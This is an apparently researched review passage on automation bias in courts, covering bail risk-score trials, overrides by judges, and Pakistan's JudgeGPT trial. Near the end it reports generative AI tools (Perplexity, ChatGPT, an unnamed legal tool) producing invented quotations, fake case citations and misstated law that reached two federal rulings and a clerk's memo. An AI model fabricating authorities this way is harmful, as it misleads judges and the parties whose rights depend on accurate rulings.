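Prior attitudes may also affect whether people notice that a system is biased. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach (2024), in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, gave some of their 260 participants a hiring algorithm that discriminated against some job applicants. Direct questions showed that about 60% of those participants had not noticed the bias. People with more negative attitudes towards those applicants' group were more likely to miss it. Participants still changed the biased algorithm's scores more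 often than an unbiased algorithm's, so some seem to have corrected individual scores without recognising the pattern.

### How an experiment's design changes the result

The experiments differ in how often people saw advice, how often it was wrong and whether they could tell it was wrong. Raji and Liu (2025) argue in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* that these design choices can change how readily a judge follows a system. They model the probability that a judge follows a recommendation that conflicts with the judge's own view, which is close to Guo and colleagues' definition of reliance. In their models, this probability depends on the cases the judge has already seen, whereas most studies treat it as a fixed trait of the judge.

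In one model, judges follow a score only if they see it often enough to make it part of their routine. Suppose a judge will use scores only when they accompany more than 60% of cases. A trial that provides a score in every second case would find no effect, because the judge would ignore the scores. If the court then introduced scores in every case, the judge would start following them, and the trial would have given false reassurance. The example is extreme, but the randomised trial of the PSA in Wisconsin showed the score only in even-numbered cases.

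In a second model, a judge may have limited capacity to act on a system's high-risk warnings and pay less attention to them as they become more frequent. Researchers can therefore change the result by moving the cut-off for "high risk" while keeping the predictions the same. In a third model, judges follow the system less after seeing it make mistakes.

These models are hypotheses. The third fits Manzey's students but not Grgić-Hlača's participants, who did not respond to feedback. It might still help explain why so few of Agudo and colleagues' participants accepted a wrong rating. One rating in three was wrong, and it contradicted all the statements, so people could recognise the error without feedback. Courts would probably not keep using a system that was so often and so obviously wrong. People might defer more to a system whose errors were rarer and harder to see.

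Agudo and colleagues acknowledge that more ambiguous cases would probably have produced more agreement with the AI. They contrast their results with RisCanvi, the Catalan prison system on which they modelled their experiment, where officials depart from the tool's rating only 3.2% of the time. But that figure includes every case in which the officials would have reached the same rating themselves, so it can't be compared with how often participants accepted wrong ratings.

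### From mock judges to judges

Grgić-Hlača and colleagues chose lay participants because judges differ in their experience with risk scores and come from courts with different attitudes to detention, which could obscure the effect of the advice. But an experiment without judges cannot show whether legal training or years of practice change that effect. The anchoring research suggests that training would not eliminate a number's influence. It is less informative about whether judges would notice that a system had misread the evidence.

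The meaning of "accuracy" also varies between studies. Grgić-Hlača's and Green and Chen's studies compared participants' answers with records of what defendants did. Agudo's compared them with other people's ratings of the witness statements. For the six cases added in the second experiment, 52 employees of a technology company provided the ratings. A mock judge who disagreed with the raters counted as wrong, even though a court might have found the disagreement reasonable.

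The safeguards discussed earlier, such as a defence lawyer who can point out the error, could make wrong advice less harmful in court than it was in these experiments. But a real file is longer and less one-sided than five or seven witness statements, so a judge may find it harder to recognise that the system is wrong.

In all of these experiments, participants could also compare the rating, score or prediction with information they already had. A summary or draft ruling would present the evidence as well as suggest a conclusion, so someone who relied on it might never see a statement that contradicted it. Low acceptance of an obviously wrong rating gives little reason to expect that they would check the original evidence.

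## Risk scores in American courts: how often judges follow and overrule them

American field studies record how often judges follow or override a risk score, and sometimes what the defendants did next. They come closer to showing how people with real judicial power treat a score, which experiments with mock judges cannot show. But the field studies seldom identify the cases in which the score was wrong, which is where automation bias would appear.

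The strongest of them is a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), the nine-factor pretrial score. More than 40 American jurisdictions have adopted the PSA, according to MDRC's *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment*, which examined one of the first to adopt it, Mecklenburg County in North Carolina.

### From a criminal record to a recommendation

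Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic foundation, paid for the PSA's development, which ended in 2013. The developers wanted a score that would work anywhere in the United States and would not require an interview with the arrested person, according to *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020), an interim report on the trial. The PSA therefore uses only the person's age, current charge and criminal record (including missed court dates). It does not use race or gender.

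A court employee looks up these facts and assigns points for them. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the developers appear to have taken the point values from a logistic regression (a standard method for estimating the chance of a yes-or-no outcome) and rounded them to make scoring easier. The points convert into two scores from 1 (lowest risk) to 6 (highest), one for missing court and one for a new arrest. A separate flag marks people with an elevated risk of arrest for a violent crime.

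The recommendation comes from a second formula, the Decision Making Framework, which combines the scores with state law, local policy and the resources available for supervision. The scoring is the same everywhere, but each jurisdiction can have its own framework. A judge who overrides the recommendation may therefore accept the prediction and disagree only with the jurisdiction's policy on how much risk to tolerate.

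In Dane County the main choice was between a signature bond, which lets people leave jail on a written promise to return to court, and cash bail, which requires them to deposit money first. This choice does not fully determine who goes free, because some people pay the bail, and some with signature bonds stay in jail because another authority, such as the immigration service, has asked the jail to hold them.

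### How the trial worked

Judicial officers called commissioners run the first hearings in Dane County, and judges normally take over afterwards. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes a trial there that ran from the middle of 2017 to the end of 2019. The clerk's office calculated the PSA for everyone, but the commissioner received a printout with the scores, the recommendation and the facts behind them only if the case number ended in an even digit. Prosecutors could not manipulate the case numbers, so the assignment was effectively random.

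In both groups the commissioner had a police officer's sworn account of the incident. Defence lawyers sometimes described the defendant's job, family and time in the area, and prosecutors sometimes added details about the arrest or the criminal record. So a commissioner without the printout could still learn much of what went into the score.

The published analyses cover 1,891 cases from the first year, about 40% of all cases in the trial, and include only each person's first case. Harvard Gazette's *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), a news report on the research, describes a single judge presiding over the hearings, while the county's reports refer to commissioners in the plural. Either way, the results reflect the decisions of very few people.

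### Agreement with a recommendation nobody has shown

The clerk's office scored everyone, so Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) could compare decisions with recommendations even in cases where the commissioner had not seen the recommendation (*Does AI help humans make better decisions?*). The percentages below for each type of recommendation are calculated from their published counts.

| | Printout withheld (943 cases) | Printout shown (948 cases) |
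|---|---|---|
| Agreed when the PSA recommended a signature bond | 510 of 599 (85%) | 543 of 613 (89%) |
| Agreed when the PSA recommended cash bail | 149 of 344 (43%) | 173 of 335 (52%) |
| Agreed overall | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Signature bonds issued | 705 | 705 |

In the trial's own table, decisions matched the recommendations in 70% of hearings without the printout. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give this figure as the rate at which judges who received the recommendations followed them, and the Harvard Gazette likewise describes the judge as rejecting 30% of them. Neither figure measures deference, because a judge cannot follow or reject a recommendation without seeing it.

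Some of the 70% agreement is coincidence. In hearings without the printout, commissioners issued signature bonds in 75% of cases, and the PSA recommended them in 64%. At those rates, decisions and recommendations would have matched about 57% of the time even if they had been unrelated.

Most of the remaining agreement probably arose because the commissioners and the PSA considered similar facts. In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce the bail decisions of 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas, using short sequences of questions about facts such as the defendant's age and earlier warrants. For 17 of the magistrates, sequences of at most five questions reproduced at least 85% of the decisions.

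That figure overstates how predictable the magistrates were. The researchers first set aside the decisions that none of their good models could predict, which made up between 2% and 33% of each magistrate's cases. The magistrates also refused release without payment in 82.5% of all cases, so a rule that always predicted refusal would have done fairly well. Any risk scores they saw could also have made their decisions more regular. But the study makes it plausible that a judge could often agree with a simple formula without consulting it.

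The same study suggests that agreement rates will vary between judges for reasons unrelated to deference. Individual magistrates ruled the same way on similar cases 76% of the time, but two different magistrates did so only about 55% of the time. A score would therefore match some judges' habits much better than others'. If a court's agreement rate rose after a new judge arrived, that would not by itself show that the court had become more deferential.

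### What the printout changed

Commissioners who saw the printout disagreed with the recommendation 5.6 percentage points less often than those who did not, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2 to 10 points. Those without the printout disagreed in 30.1% of cases, so the printout prevented about 19% of the disagreements that would otherwise have occurred. This 19% is a rough estimate of reliance as Guo and colleagues define it, and it assumes that nobody moved away from the recommendation after seeing it. It is close to the 23% of disagreements in which Grgić-Hlača's lay participants switched to the program's prediction.

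The total number of signature bonds did not change. With the printout, commissioners imposed cash bail more often on people for whom the PSA recommended it and less often on everyone else, and the two changes cancelled out. A researcher who looked only at the overall rate of cash bail would have concluded that the printout had no influence.

Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024) summarize the full trial's results in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*. They report a larger shift among people with high scores. When the score for a new arrest was 5 out of 6, commissioners issued signature bonds in 58% of cases without the printout and 45% with it. Most of that drop was offset by more cash bail of $500 or less. In the first year's data, Greiner and colleagues had also found that bail decisions varied less when commissioners had the printout.

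These shifts are evidence that the printout influenced decisions, but commissioners may not have been deferring to its recommendation. The printout also listed the person's criminal history, so some commissioners may have responded to a conviction they would otherwise have missed. The prosecutor and the defence lawyer received the printout too, and may have changed what they asked for. The trial cannot separate these effects from the effect of the recommendation, because no group received the criminal history alone.

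A commissioner who openly follows the recommendation may still have considered the evidence. PBS Wisconsin reported on a Dane County hearing for a man with three pending misdemeanour cases and a missed court date. The prosecution asked for $300 in cash bail, and the defence asked for a signature bond. Asmus, who was presiding, called it a close call and said, "I'll order a signature bond and go along with the Public Safety Assessment." Asmus had heard both sides and seems to have used the score to break a tie. That is a sensible way to use a moderately informative score, but in the trial's data it would look the same as a decision made without listening to either lawyer.

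The 5.6-point estimate could also be too low. Dane County introduced the PSA about a month before the trial began, and commissioners continued to see it in half of their cases. They may have learned which records led to which recommendations and applied the same pattern when they had no printout. That would have raised agreement in the comparison group and hidden some of the score's influence. Ben-Michael and colleagues assume that one case did not affect the next. They limited the analysis to each person's first arrest to make the assumption more credible, but a commissioner could still have learned the formula from other people's cases.

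### Whether the printout changed the number of errors

Following more recommendations improves decisions only if the additional ones are right. Ben-Michael and colleagues counted two kinds of error: imposing cash bail on someone who would have attended court and committed no new offence on a signature bond, and giving a signature bond to someone who then misses court or commits a new offence. Their main published results use new arrests as the outcome.

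Unnecessary cash bail is hard to count because of the missing-outcome problem. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, says this problem arises from using data collected under the system that researchers hope to improve. Researchers can use random assignment to measure the change in unnecessary cash bail without knowing how common it is.

Suppose that 70 of every 100 people in each group would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. Nobody knows this number, but random assignment makes it about the same in both groups. If 52 of these people receive signature bonds in one group and 53 in the other, then 18 and 17 of them receive unnecessary cash bail. The difference is one person whether the unknown number is 70 or 75. In general:

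*change in unnecessary cash bail = −(change in signature bonds followed by good behaviour)*

Neither kind of error, nor the total, changed significantly when commissioners had the printout. This held for men and women and for white and non-white defendants. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi take the result as a sign that risk scores are far from transforming criminal justice.

This result is weak evidence about automation bias, however, because the printout changed so few decisions. Even if every extra agreement had been a mistake, the overall error rate would have risen by only 5.6 percentage points. A rough calculation from the counts in Imai and colleagues' earlier analysis puts the error rate 1.7 points lower with the printout, plus or minus about seven points. Ben-Michael and colleagues used a more refined method and describe their estimates as relatively precise, but the first year's data could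 hardly have shown whether the printout's influence was entirely harmful or harmless.

The full trial, which included more cases, also found no effect on outcomes. New arrests occurred in 28% of cases with the printout and 27% without it. But this comparison can reveal bad decisions only if the type of bail affects what people do, and Danser and colleagues estimate that it did for only about 5% of those arrested. If they are right, commissioners could have followed many poor recommendations, and wrongly required people to pay bail, without changing the rate of new arrests.

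The trial gives clearer evidence about the quality of the recommendations. The PSA recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, while commissioners imposed it in about 25%. Ben-Michael and colleagues estimate that always following the PSA would have led to substantially more unnecessary cash bail than the commissioners imposed on their own. Greiner told the Harvard Gazette that the tool seemed to have been too harsh. The county's framework turns the scores into recommendations, so the county could make the recommendations more lenient without changing the scores.

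Whether the commissioners' decisions were better overall depends on how harmful one considers each kind of error. The analysis favours the commissioners if unnecessary cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a signature bond followed by a new arrest. Below that ratio it favours neither. Danser and colleagues add that people with low and high scores missed court at surprisingly similar rates, so the PSA distinguished poorly between them and was not a much better guide than the judgment of the commissioners who often overrode it.

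### Overrides in Virginia and among 62 bail judges

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also summarise Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac's 2024 study of sentencing in Virginia. In 2003 the state introduced a tool meant to keep low-risk offenders out of prison, but judges often overrode it. Age, marital status and employment were linked to sentences more lenient than the tool recommended, while Black defendants received longer ones.

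The link with age may reflect views about blame rather than a mistake about risk. Courts often treat young people more leniently because they consider them less blameworthy, whereas a risk tool may treat youth as a sign of higher risk, so a judge can believe the score and still override it. The link with race is more worrying because, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi suggest, it may reflect bias against people outside the judge's own group. If so, judges might be showing selective adherence, following the tool less when it recommends leniency for a Black defendant.

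Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the tool's recommendations to keep offenders out of prison. Fewer people would have gone to prison, sentences would have been shorter, and reoffending would have risen slightly. This result depends on the doubtful assumption, discussed earlier, that imprisoned people would have reoffended as often as released people with the same score. If the estimate is roughly right, Virginia's judges prevented some of the reduction in imprisonment that the legislature wanted by not always following the recommendations.

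The tool's influence in Virginia declined over the years. This fits poorly with the attentional model described earlier, under which judges should have checked the tool less as they got used to it, and so followed it more. The decline may have had other causes, such as new judges arriving or the novelty wearing off. It was also measured across all cases together, so judges could have followed the tool less overall while continuing to accept it without question in a few kinds of case. Still, it is the best available evidence on long-term use.

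A high override rate is little evidence of whether the overrides were good decisions. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang examined the quality of overrides in a 2025 study of 62 bail judges, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also describe. Because the court assigned cases at random, the researchers could compare judges who had received similar defendants. Some judges did better than the algorithm's recommendations, while others did worse.

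To find out why, the researchers collected details from case reports, including aggravating circumstances, homelessness and a pretrial officer's recommendation. They then trained models to predict each group's decisions. Adding the details improved the predictions for the successful judges and worsened them for the others, which suggests that the successful judges used the reports more consistently. The successful judges were significantly less likely to release people whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or violent charges against an adult. The less successful judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, although this did not predict misconduct particularly well.

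The explanation is tentative because it rests on only 62 judges. If it is right, the information that justifies a good override is often in the case report but missing from the score, so a judge who relied on the score instead of the report would miss it. But a judge who reads the report and gives too much weight to a striking detail can do worse than one who follows the score. Telling judges to override more often, or less often, would therefore improve some judges' decisions and worsen others'.

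### Do judges rely on scores too much or too little?

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that this research does not suggest that judges rely too heavily on these systems or use them as mental shortcuts. They cite the frequent overrides, the null result in Dane County and the declining influence in Virginia, and think these findings should ease lawyers' fears about automation bias. They acknowledge that the high-quality studies cover few tools, mostly in the United States, and that more research over time could lead to a different conclusion.

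Other field evidence adds little. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 2019 meta-analysis of 22 observational studies in which the use of risk tools was associated with lower rates of imprisonment (odds ratio 0.63) and reoffending (0.85). More than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. Mecklenburg County released more defendants after adopting the PSA, but it changed other policies at the same time. Even a reliable estimate of such effects would not show whether judges had checked the scores.

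The argument from Dane County's null result has another weakness. When only two decisions are possible, each additional agreement with a recommendation either corrects a mistake or creates one. So if agreement rises but the number of errors stays the same, there must be as many new mistakes as corrections. This invented example has agreement rates close to Dane County's.

| Recommendation | Cases | Agreed, score hidden | Agreed, score shown | Errors, score hidden | Errors, score shown |
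|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 700 | 560 | 588 | 140 | 112 |
| Wrong | 300 | 140 | 168 | 140 | 168 |
| All | 1,000 | 700 | 756 | 280 | 280 |

Judges make the same total number of errors whether or not they see the recommendations, but seeing wrong recommendations leads to 28 more mistakes. The error rate in those cases rises from 47% to 56%, an automation bias of about nine percentage points. Finding no change in total errors is therefore compatible with automation bias, and if agreement with the recommendations also rises, the finding taken at face value implies some bias.

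The margin of error in Dane County's first-year data is so wide that the judge's overrides could be almost any mix of corrections and new mistakes. Ben-Michael and colleagues came closest to testing this directly when they analysed recommendations of cash bail and signature bonds separately. They found no significant evidence that the judge overrode either kind correctly, and no clear sign of harm.

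The choice of tool also limits the conclusion. If automation bias depends on how hard the output is to check, a short score like the PSA should produce relatively little of it, especially with two lawyers present to object. A small effect in Dane County would then be weak evidence of how the same commissioners would treat a long case summary. It would be better evidence about other short scores whose inputs the judge can see.

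Dane County may also be unusually careful. Its officials asked for the trial to find out whether the score worked, and researchers observed hearings and interviewed staff. Commissioners may think harder about a score when they know researchers are studying how they use it. Judges in a busy court that adopts a tool without any evaluation could defer to it more, though no comparable trial has tested this.

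Defenders of the optimistic view can reply that these objections give too much weight to what might be hidden. Commissioners who had the printout overrode 162 of 335 recommendations of cash bail, or 48%. People who used the recommendation as a substitute for the hearing would not reject it nearly half the time. The commissioners were also much more likely to override harsh recommendations than lenient ones, so they were not simply choosing the cautious option to protect themselves from blame.

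This reply is convincing against the claim that judges routinely defer to simple risk scores, but it does not rule out occasional deference. A judge who overrides half of the recommendations may still accept some of the others without checking them. An override also does not prove that the judge examined the evidence, since a commissioner who dislikes cash bail could reject most recommendations of it without reading the file. A score may also have little influence because judges already defer to someone else. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 1975 study in which judges said they weighed many factors when setting bail but appeared to rely almost exclusively on the prosecutor.

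Judges can also rely on scores too little, but this is a problem only if the score is better than the judge. The score used in Dane County apparently was not. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues' study of bail judges, discussed earlier, suggests that a better algorithm could outperform judges. The judges released defendants with a predicted 75% risk of misconduct, mostly missed court dates, almost as often as those with a 48% risk. They tended to release high-risk people who faced minor charges and to treat low-risk people as dangerous when the charge was serious. In simulations, following the algorithm's recommendations could have reduced misconduct by up to 24.7%, or the number of people in jail by up to 41.9%. Judges who often overrode a tool that accurate would do considerable harm, even if they showed no automation bias.

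The field studies give good reason to doubt that American judges automatically follow simple risk scores, but they provide little information about what happens when a score is wrong. A trial like Dane County's could test this more directly if researchers audited the scores afterwards for factual mistakes, such as a conviction that belonged to someone else or a court date wrongly recorded as missed. They could then compare decisions in the affected cases with and without the printout. They would not have to predict what a detained person would have done, because the criminal record would show that the score was wrong. Such mistakes occur in court data. When Manchanda and colleagues checked a sample of the decisions that their models could not explain, they traced all of them to errors in the records, charges from outside the county, or details missing from the database.

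## Generative AI in court work: the trial with 1,559 Pakistani judges

An auditor can check a risk score for factual mistakes by comparing a few inputs with the criminal record. A generative AI assistant's text is much harder to audit, because any sentence in a research answer, summary or draft ruling may be wrong, and wrong sentences usually read as smoothly as correct ones.

A draft ruling is usually much harder to verify than a short score. Suppose a draft contains 60 checkable statements, each with an independent 99% chance of being right. The chance that all 60 are right is 0.99⁶⁰, or about 55%, so nearly half of such drafts contain at least one error. If a draft has a single error and the judge checks ten statements at random, the chance of finding it is one in six.

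A judge's reliance on a draft is also harder to measure than reliance on a recommendation. A judge either follows a recommendation of cash bail or overrides it, but can keep a draft's outcome while deleting one paragraph and rewriting the rest. Judges may also read the draft before forming a view of their own, and researchers then cannot count how often it changed their minds.

The main evidence on judges who use a generative AI assistant comes from *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026), which reports a randomised trial in Pakistan's trial courts. The trial helps show how judges use the software and what effect training has, but it does not measure automation bias.

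### JudgeGPT and the three groups

The three researchers built the assistant, JudgeGPT, with Pakistan's Federal Judicial Academy, which trains the country's judges. It runs on OpenAI's GPT-4 family of models, which is now several generations old. When a judge asks a question, the software searches 128,292 judicial opinions and 943 statutes by keyword. It selects the ten best-matching passages, each up to several hundred words long, and adds them to the question before the model writes an answer. The model has hidden instructions to cite only the cases it has received. Footnotes in the answer link to the passages.

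This design makes invented cases less likely, and the links make it quick to check that an authority exists. Checking that the passage supports the sentence takes longer, because an excerpt from a long judgment may describe an argument that the court went on to reject. The links also don't show precedents that the search missed. A keyword search can easily miss those that discuss the same issue in different words, and the collection of opinions ends in 2024.

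The participants had volunteered and made up about half of Pakistan's trial judges. The researchers assigned them to three groups.

| Group | Judges | Access to JudgeGPT | Course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted training | 1,197 | Yes | Using JudgeGPT in judicial work |
| Generic training | 180 | Yes | Technology and law |
| Control | 182 | No | Technology and law |

Both courses had six lectures, homework and a final project. In the targeted course, judges practised legal research, summarising and drafting with JudgeGPT. The lecturer showed them helpful and problematic answers, and they repeatedly checked citations and compared the output with its sources. The generic course covered search tools, machine learning and the limits and biases of AI, but gave no instruction on JudgeGPT.

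Every group therefore heard something about AI's faults. The targeted course added practice in checking and in operating the tool, so the trial cannot separate the effects of the two.

The groups also started at different times. According to the trial plan, *Courts of Tomorrow Experimental Design* (2024), 979 judges signed up in February 2024. The researchers randomly assigned 487 to start at once and 492 to wait until September, and all 979 took the targeted course. Only the remaining 218 judges in the targeted group started in February 2025, with the generic and control groups. Judges who signed up in the first round may have been keener on AI than later participants.

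### How much the judges used it

Mehmood and colleagues report that targeted training increased use fourfold compared with generic training. Their main estimates show a larger gap, with about 212 prompts per judge for targeted training and about 25 for generic training. But many of the judges with targeted training had started months earlier, so they had more time to use the tool. A fairer comparison counts from the week each judge gained access. After 40 weeks, judges with targeted training had sent more than 200 prompts on average and those with generic training fewer than 50, which fits the fourfold figure. The gap in logins was about threefold.

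In a survey about three months after the courses, 55% of control judges also said they used generative AI in their judicial work at least once or twice a week, presumably through public tools such as ChatGPT. Targeted training raised that share by 13 percentage points. For only the targeted judges who had started at the same time as the other two groups, the increase was about eight points and not statistically significant.

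The number of people who logged in each month peaked at 692 in March 2025 and had fallen to 234 by May 2026, out of 1,531 registered accounts. The trial is therefore poorly suited to studying whether judges check AI output less after years of regular use.

### From open questions to editing

The researchers had a language model sort the judges' conversations with JudgeGPT by task. The table shows the six most common tasks and the share of a judge's conversations that each made up, averaged across 805 judges.

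| Task | Average share |
|---|---|
| General legal questions | 40% |
| Improving text the judge had written | 17% |
| Writing new text | 15% |
| Finding statutes or precedents | 12% |
| Advice on how to rule in a case | 8% |
| Summarising a document or answering questions about it | 4% |

Compared with generic training, targeted training shifted judges' use of AI towards improving text and summarising, and away from general legal questions. The course had recommended editing and summarising as valuable, low-risk uses, and had warned that models are especially likely to produce made-up answers to open questions.

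The shift matters partly because some outputs are harder to check than others. A judge who pastes in a draft and asks for better grammar already knows what the draft should say and can compare the two versions. Another judge asked whether a plaintiff must appear in person to file a family suit. A judge who asks that probably does not know the answer, and can verify it properly only by doing the research the question was meant to avoid.

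The shift is good evidence that training can steer judges towards tasks that are easier to check, but it does not show that they checked more carefully. The number of open questions also almost certainly rose with targeted training. These judges sent at least four times as many prompts, so the share of open questions would have had to fall by at least three-quarters to offset the increase. It cannot plausibly have fallen that far, because the share averaged 40% across all users, most of whom had taken the targeted course.

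Summaries are also less safe than the course suggested. Asking for a summary of a supplied document reduces the risk of invented precedents, but the summary may still leave out inconvenient evidence. Checking a summary against its source is easy for a one-page order but takes a lot of work for a long witness deposition.

On average, a judge handed over a substantial part of the work, such as choosing the outcome or writing the reasoning, in 18% of conversations, with little guidance beyond the facts. One judge described two brothers' dispute over their late father's business and asked, "what should be the fate of case?" Such a request is not automation bias in itself, because the judge may have gone on to study the evidence and reject the answer. But a wrong answer that the judge didn't check would do the most damage in conversations like these.

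### The estimated rise in resolved cases

The trial's best-known result is that JudgeGPT with targeted training raised the number of resolved cases by 6.3%. This figure comes from comparing districts, not the trial's three groups. Court statistics were available only by district and only up to the end of 2024, before the generic and control groups had started. The researchers therefore tested whether resolved cases rose more in 2024 in districts where a larger share of judges belonged to the first 487 to receive JudgeGPT.

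They estimated that a district would resolve 9,239 more cases a year if all its judges had JudgeGPT and targeted training. In the median district the share was about 20%, which gives

0.20 × 9,239 ≈ 1,848 extra cases.

The average district resolved 29,201 cases a year, and 1,848 is 6.3% of that.

The effect is surprisingly large for the judges involved. If a fifth of the judges produced the whole increase, each resolved about 32% more cases. Participating judges decided roughly 120 cases a month, so that would be about 38 extra. Yet in the first six months, people with accounts averaged only about ten conversations a month with JudgeGPT. Nearly four extra cases per conversation is hard to believe, unless judges reused the same text in many similar cases.

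The result calls for caution for two other reasons. The number of cases resolved nationwide rose by 50% between 2023 and 2024, from 3.3 million to almost 5 million, so the researchers had to detect a modest effect amid a much larger change. In their summary statistics, the share of treated judges also averages 1.68 and reaches 48, although a share cannot exceed 1. This may be a labelling mistake, but if the analysis used those values, a few districts with extreme figures could account for much of the result.

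The estimated increase in resolved cases stayed positive when the researchers left out one region at a time, and it was far larger than the estimates they got by reshuffling the treatment at random. Judges with JudgeGPT also did not report longer hours on research or administration. An increase is therefore plausible, but its size is much less certain than the published margin of error implies.

Even a precise estimate of the effect on output would be weak evidence about automation bias. A judge who accepts drafts without checking them will usually finish more cases than one who checks every citation, so unchecked reliance could contribute to a rise in output.

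### Appeals and writing quality

Mehmood and colleagues looked at appeals to see whether the extra speed had made decisions worse, and found no sign of a rise. In the median district, the estimated effect was a fall of about 0.2 appeals per 1,000 resolved cases, from an average of about 19. The fall was not significant under the strictest correction for testing several outcomes.

Appeals are a weak measure of errors caused by AI. A losing party may appeal a correct ruling, or accept a wrong one because they didn't notice the mistake or found an appeal too expensive. The data cover only appeals heard by other judges within the district courts, since higher courts can take years to reverse a ruling. Delay may also have lowered the recorded appeal rate, because a case resolved in December 2024 enters that year's total immediately, but an appeal against it may not appear until 2025.

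The appeal rate might barely change even if the assistant caused more wrong rulings. In a hypothetical example, a fifth of an average district's judges use the assistant and resolve about 5,840 of its cases. The assistant causes one new wrong ruling in every 100 of those cases, and one in 20 of the people harmed appeals. The district then has 58 more wrong rulings but only three more appeals, on top of about 565.

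The researchers assessed writing quality using opinions that judges had submitted as part of the course. GPT-5-mini, another OpenAI model, compared each judge's opinions from before and after the course. It picked the later opinion as the better one in about 59% of comparisons for judges with JudgeGPT and targeted training, and in 42% for the control group. A joint test of both JudgeGPT groups found no statistically significant effect (p = 0.19). The length and readability of the opinions hardly changed.

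Two Pakistani lawyers graded 90 of the pairs without knowing which opinion came first. They agreed with each other in 73% of the comparisons where neither declared a tie, and GPT agreed with them in about 71%. By that standard, the model's grades are about as good as a lawyer's. But neither the lawyers nor the model compared the opinions with the case files, so a clear, well-organised opinion could score highly even if it relied on a witness statement nobody made. The sample was also small, at 259 judges, and the opinions may not represent their ordinary work because the judges supplied them themselves.

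### Why the trial did not measure automation bias

The researchers did not plant wrong answers in JudgeGPT or check which of its answers were wrong, so the trial cannot show how much wrong advice raised judges' error rate. The results are consistent with judges catching almost all of JudgeGPT's mistakes or very few of them.

A more direct test is possible because the platform kept the chat histories and the researchers collected roughly 4,000 opinions. Lawyers could check a sample of JudgeGPT's answers for false quotations and misstated law, then see whether the same errors appeared in the judges' opinions. The published analysis cannot show whether they did, because the language model that classified the conversations read the judges' prompts but not JudgeGPT's answers. Planting errors in the answers would give a cleaner result. Researchers could do this with closed cases, since a planted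 error in a live case would probably endanger someone's rights.

The news outlet Nukta reports that a Pakistani ruling on AI in the courts listed automation bias among the dangers and told judges to "trust-but-verify". The trial shows that judges will use the tool, but not whether they verify its output.

### Two American rulings withdrawn after AI errors

Errors from generative AI have reached published rulings in the United States. In the summer of 2025, two federal judges withdrew rulings after lawyers pointed out mistakes. In letters that October, both judges explained what had happened.

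In Mississippi, Wingate (2025) wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft a temporary restraining order. According to the trade publication MeriTalk, the order named parties who were not in the case, misquoted a statute and cited declarations from four people with no connection to the case.

In New Jersey, Neals (2025) wrote that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research on a securities case, against the rules of both the judge's chambers and the law school. Grassley (2025), the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, listed in a letter the errors that the defendants' lawyers had reported in the opinion. The opinion attributed two invented quotations to the defendants and others to court decisions that did not contain them. It also described motions to dismiss as denied in cases where judges had granted them.

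| | Mississippi | New Jersey |
|---|---|---|
| Who used AI | Law clerk | Law school intern |
| Check that failed | Draft skipped citation checks and final review | Draft skipped citation checks and the usual layers of review |
| Who raised the errors | The defendants | The defendants' lawyers |
| Time before withdrawal | 3 days | 23 days |
| New safeguard | Second clerk reviews each draft; staff attach printed copies of cited cases | Written ban on generative AI for research and drafting; stricter review |

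Both judges wrote that staff had published an early draft by mistake. If so, the errors remained because nobody carried out the review. The letters don't show whether either judge had read the draft before its release, so they are weak evidence of automation bias in the judges themselves. The clerk and the intern are more likely to have shown it, but the letters don't describe what they checked. Neals also wrote that the intern had not disclosed using ChatGPT. A judge who doesn't know that AI was used may assume a person did the research and check it less than an AI draft.

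The New Jersey case shows how outcome measures can miss such errors. When Neals issued a new opinion in August, he again denied the defendants' motion to dismiss. A study that counted changed outcomes would have recorded no harm, although the first opinion had attributed statements to the defendants that they never made. The defendants were also well placed to notice the false quotations. An error about a neutral fact, or one that helped the side with the better lawyers, could have gone unnoticed for longer.

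Wingate's printed cases make it easier to check quotations from precedents, but a reviewer would still have to check the court file to discover that a declaration came from someone outside the case. Neals had already banned generative AI, but only verbally. A written ban is clearer, though it still depends on staff obeying it or a reviewer noticing that they haven't.

### How many federal judges use AI

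Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, surveyed a random sample of 502 American federal judges in December 2025, and 112 replied. Of those, 61.6% had used at least one of the listed AI tools in their judicial work, but only 22.4% did so weekly or daily. With so few replies, the 22.4% figure has a margin of error of about eight points. The error could be larger if judges interested in AI were more likely to answer, or if judges were reluctant to admit using it.

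The judges most commonly reported using AI for legal research (30.0%), followed by reviewing documents (15.5%). Only two judges (1.8%) said they used it to draft documents filed in cases, and five (4.5%) used it to inform decisions. These figures probably understate how much AI-generated material reaches judges, because the judges reported more use by others in their chambers than by themselves. Staff used AI for legal research according to 39.8% of the judges, and some judges did not know what their staff did.

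Fifteen judges reported using an AI tool in answer to one question but said in answer to another that they did not use AI in their work. Some may have forgotten an occasional search, or may not think of an AI feature inside a familiar legal database as AI.

Judges used specialised legal tools more than general chatbots. This should reduce the number of invented cases, since these tools can draw on a database of real ones. Jaitley and colleagues note that other errors, such as a wrong summary of what a court decided, are harder to eliminate. These errors are also harder for a judge to detect than invented cases, because the citation is real. One judge said that a clerk, after writing a memo herself, asked an AI tool to write one on the same question, and ten of the 11 cases it cited were fake. The clerk had just researched the question, so she was unusually well prepared to check the result.

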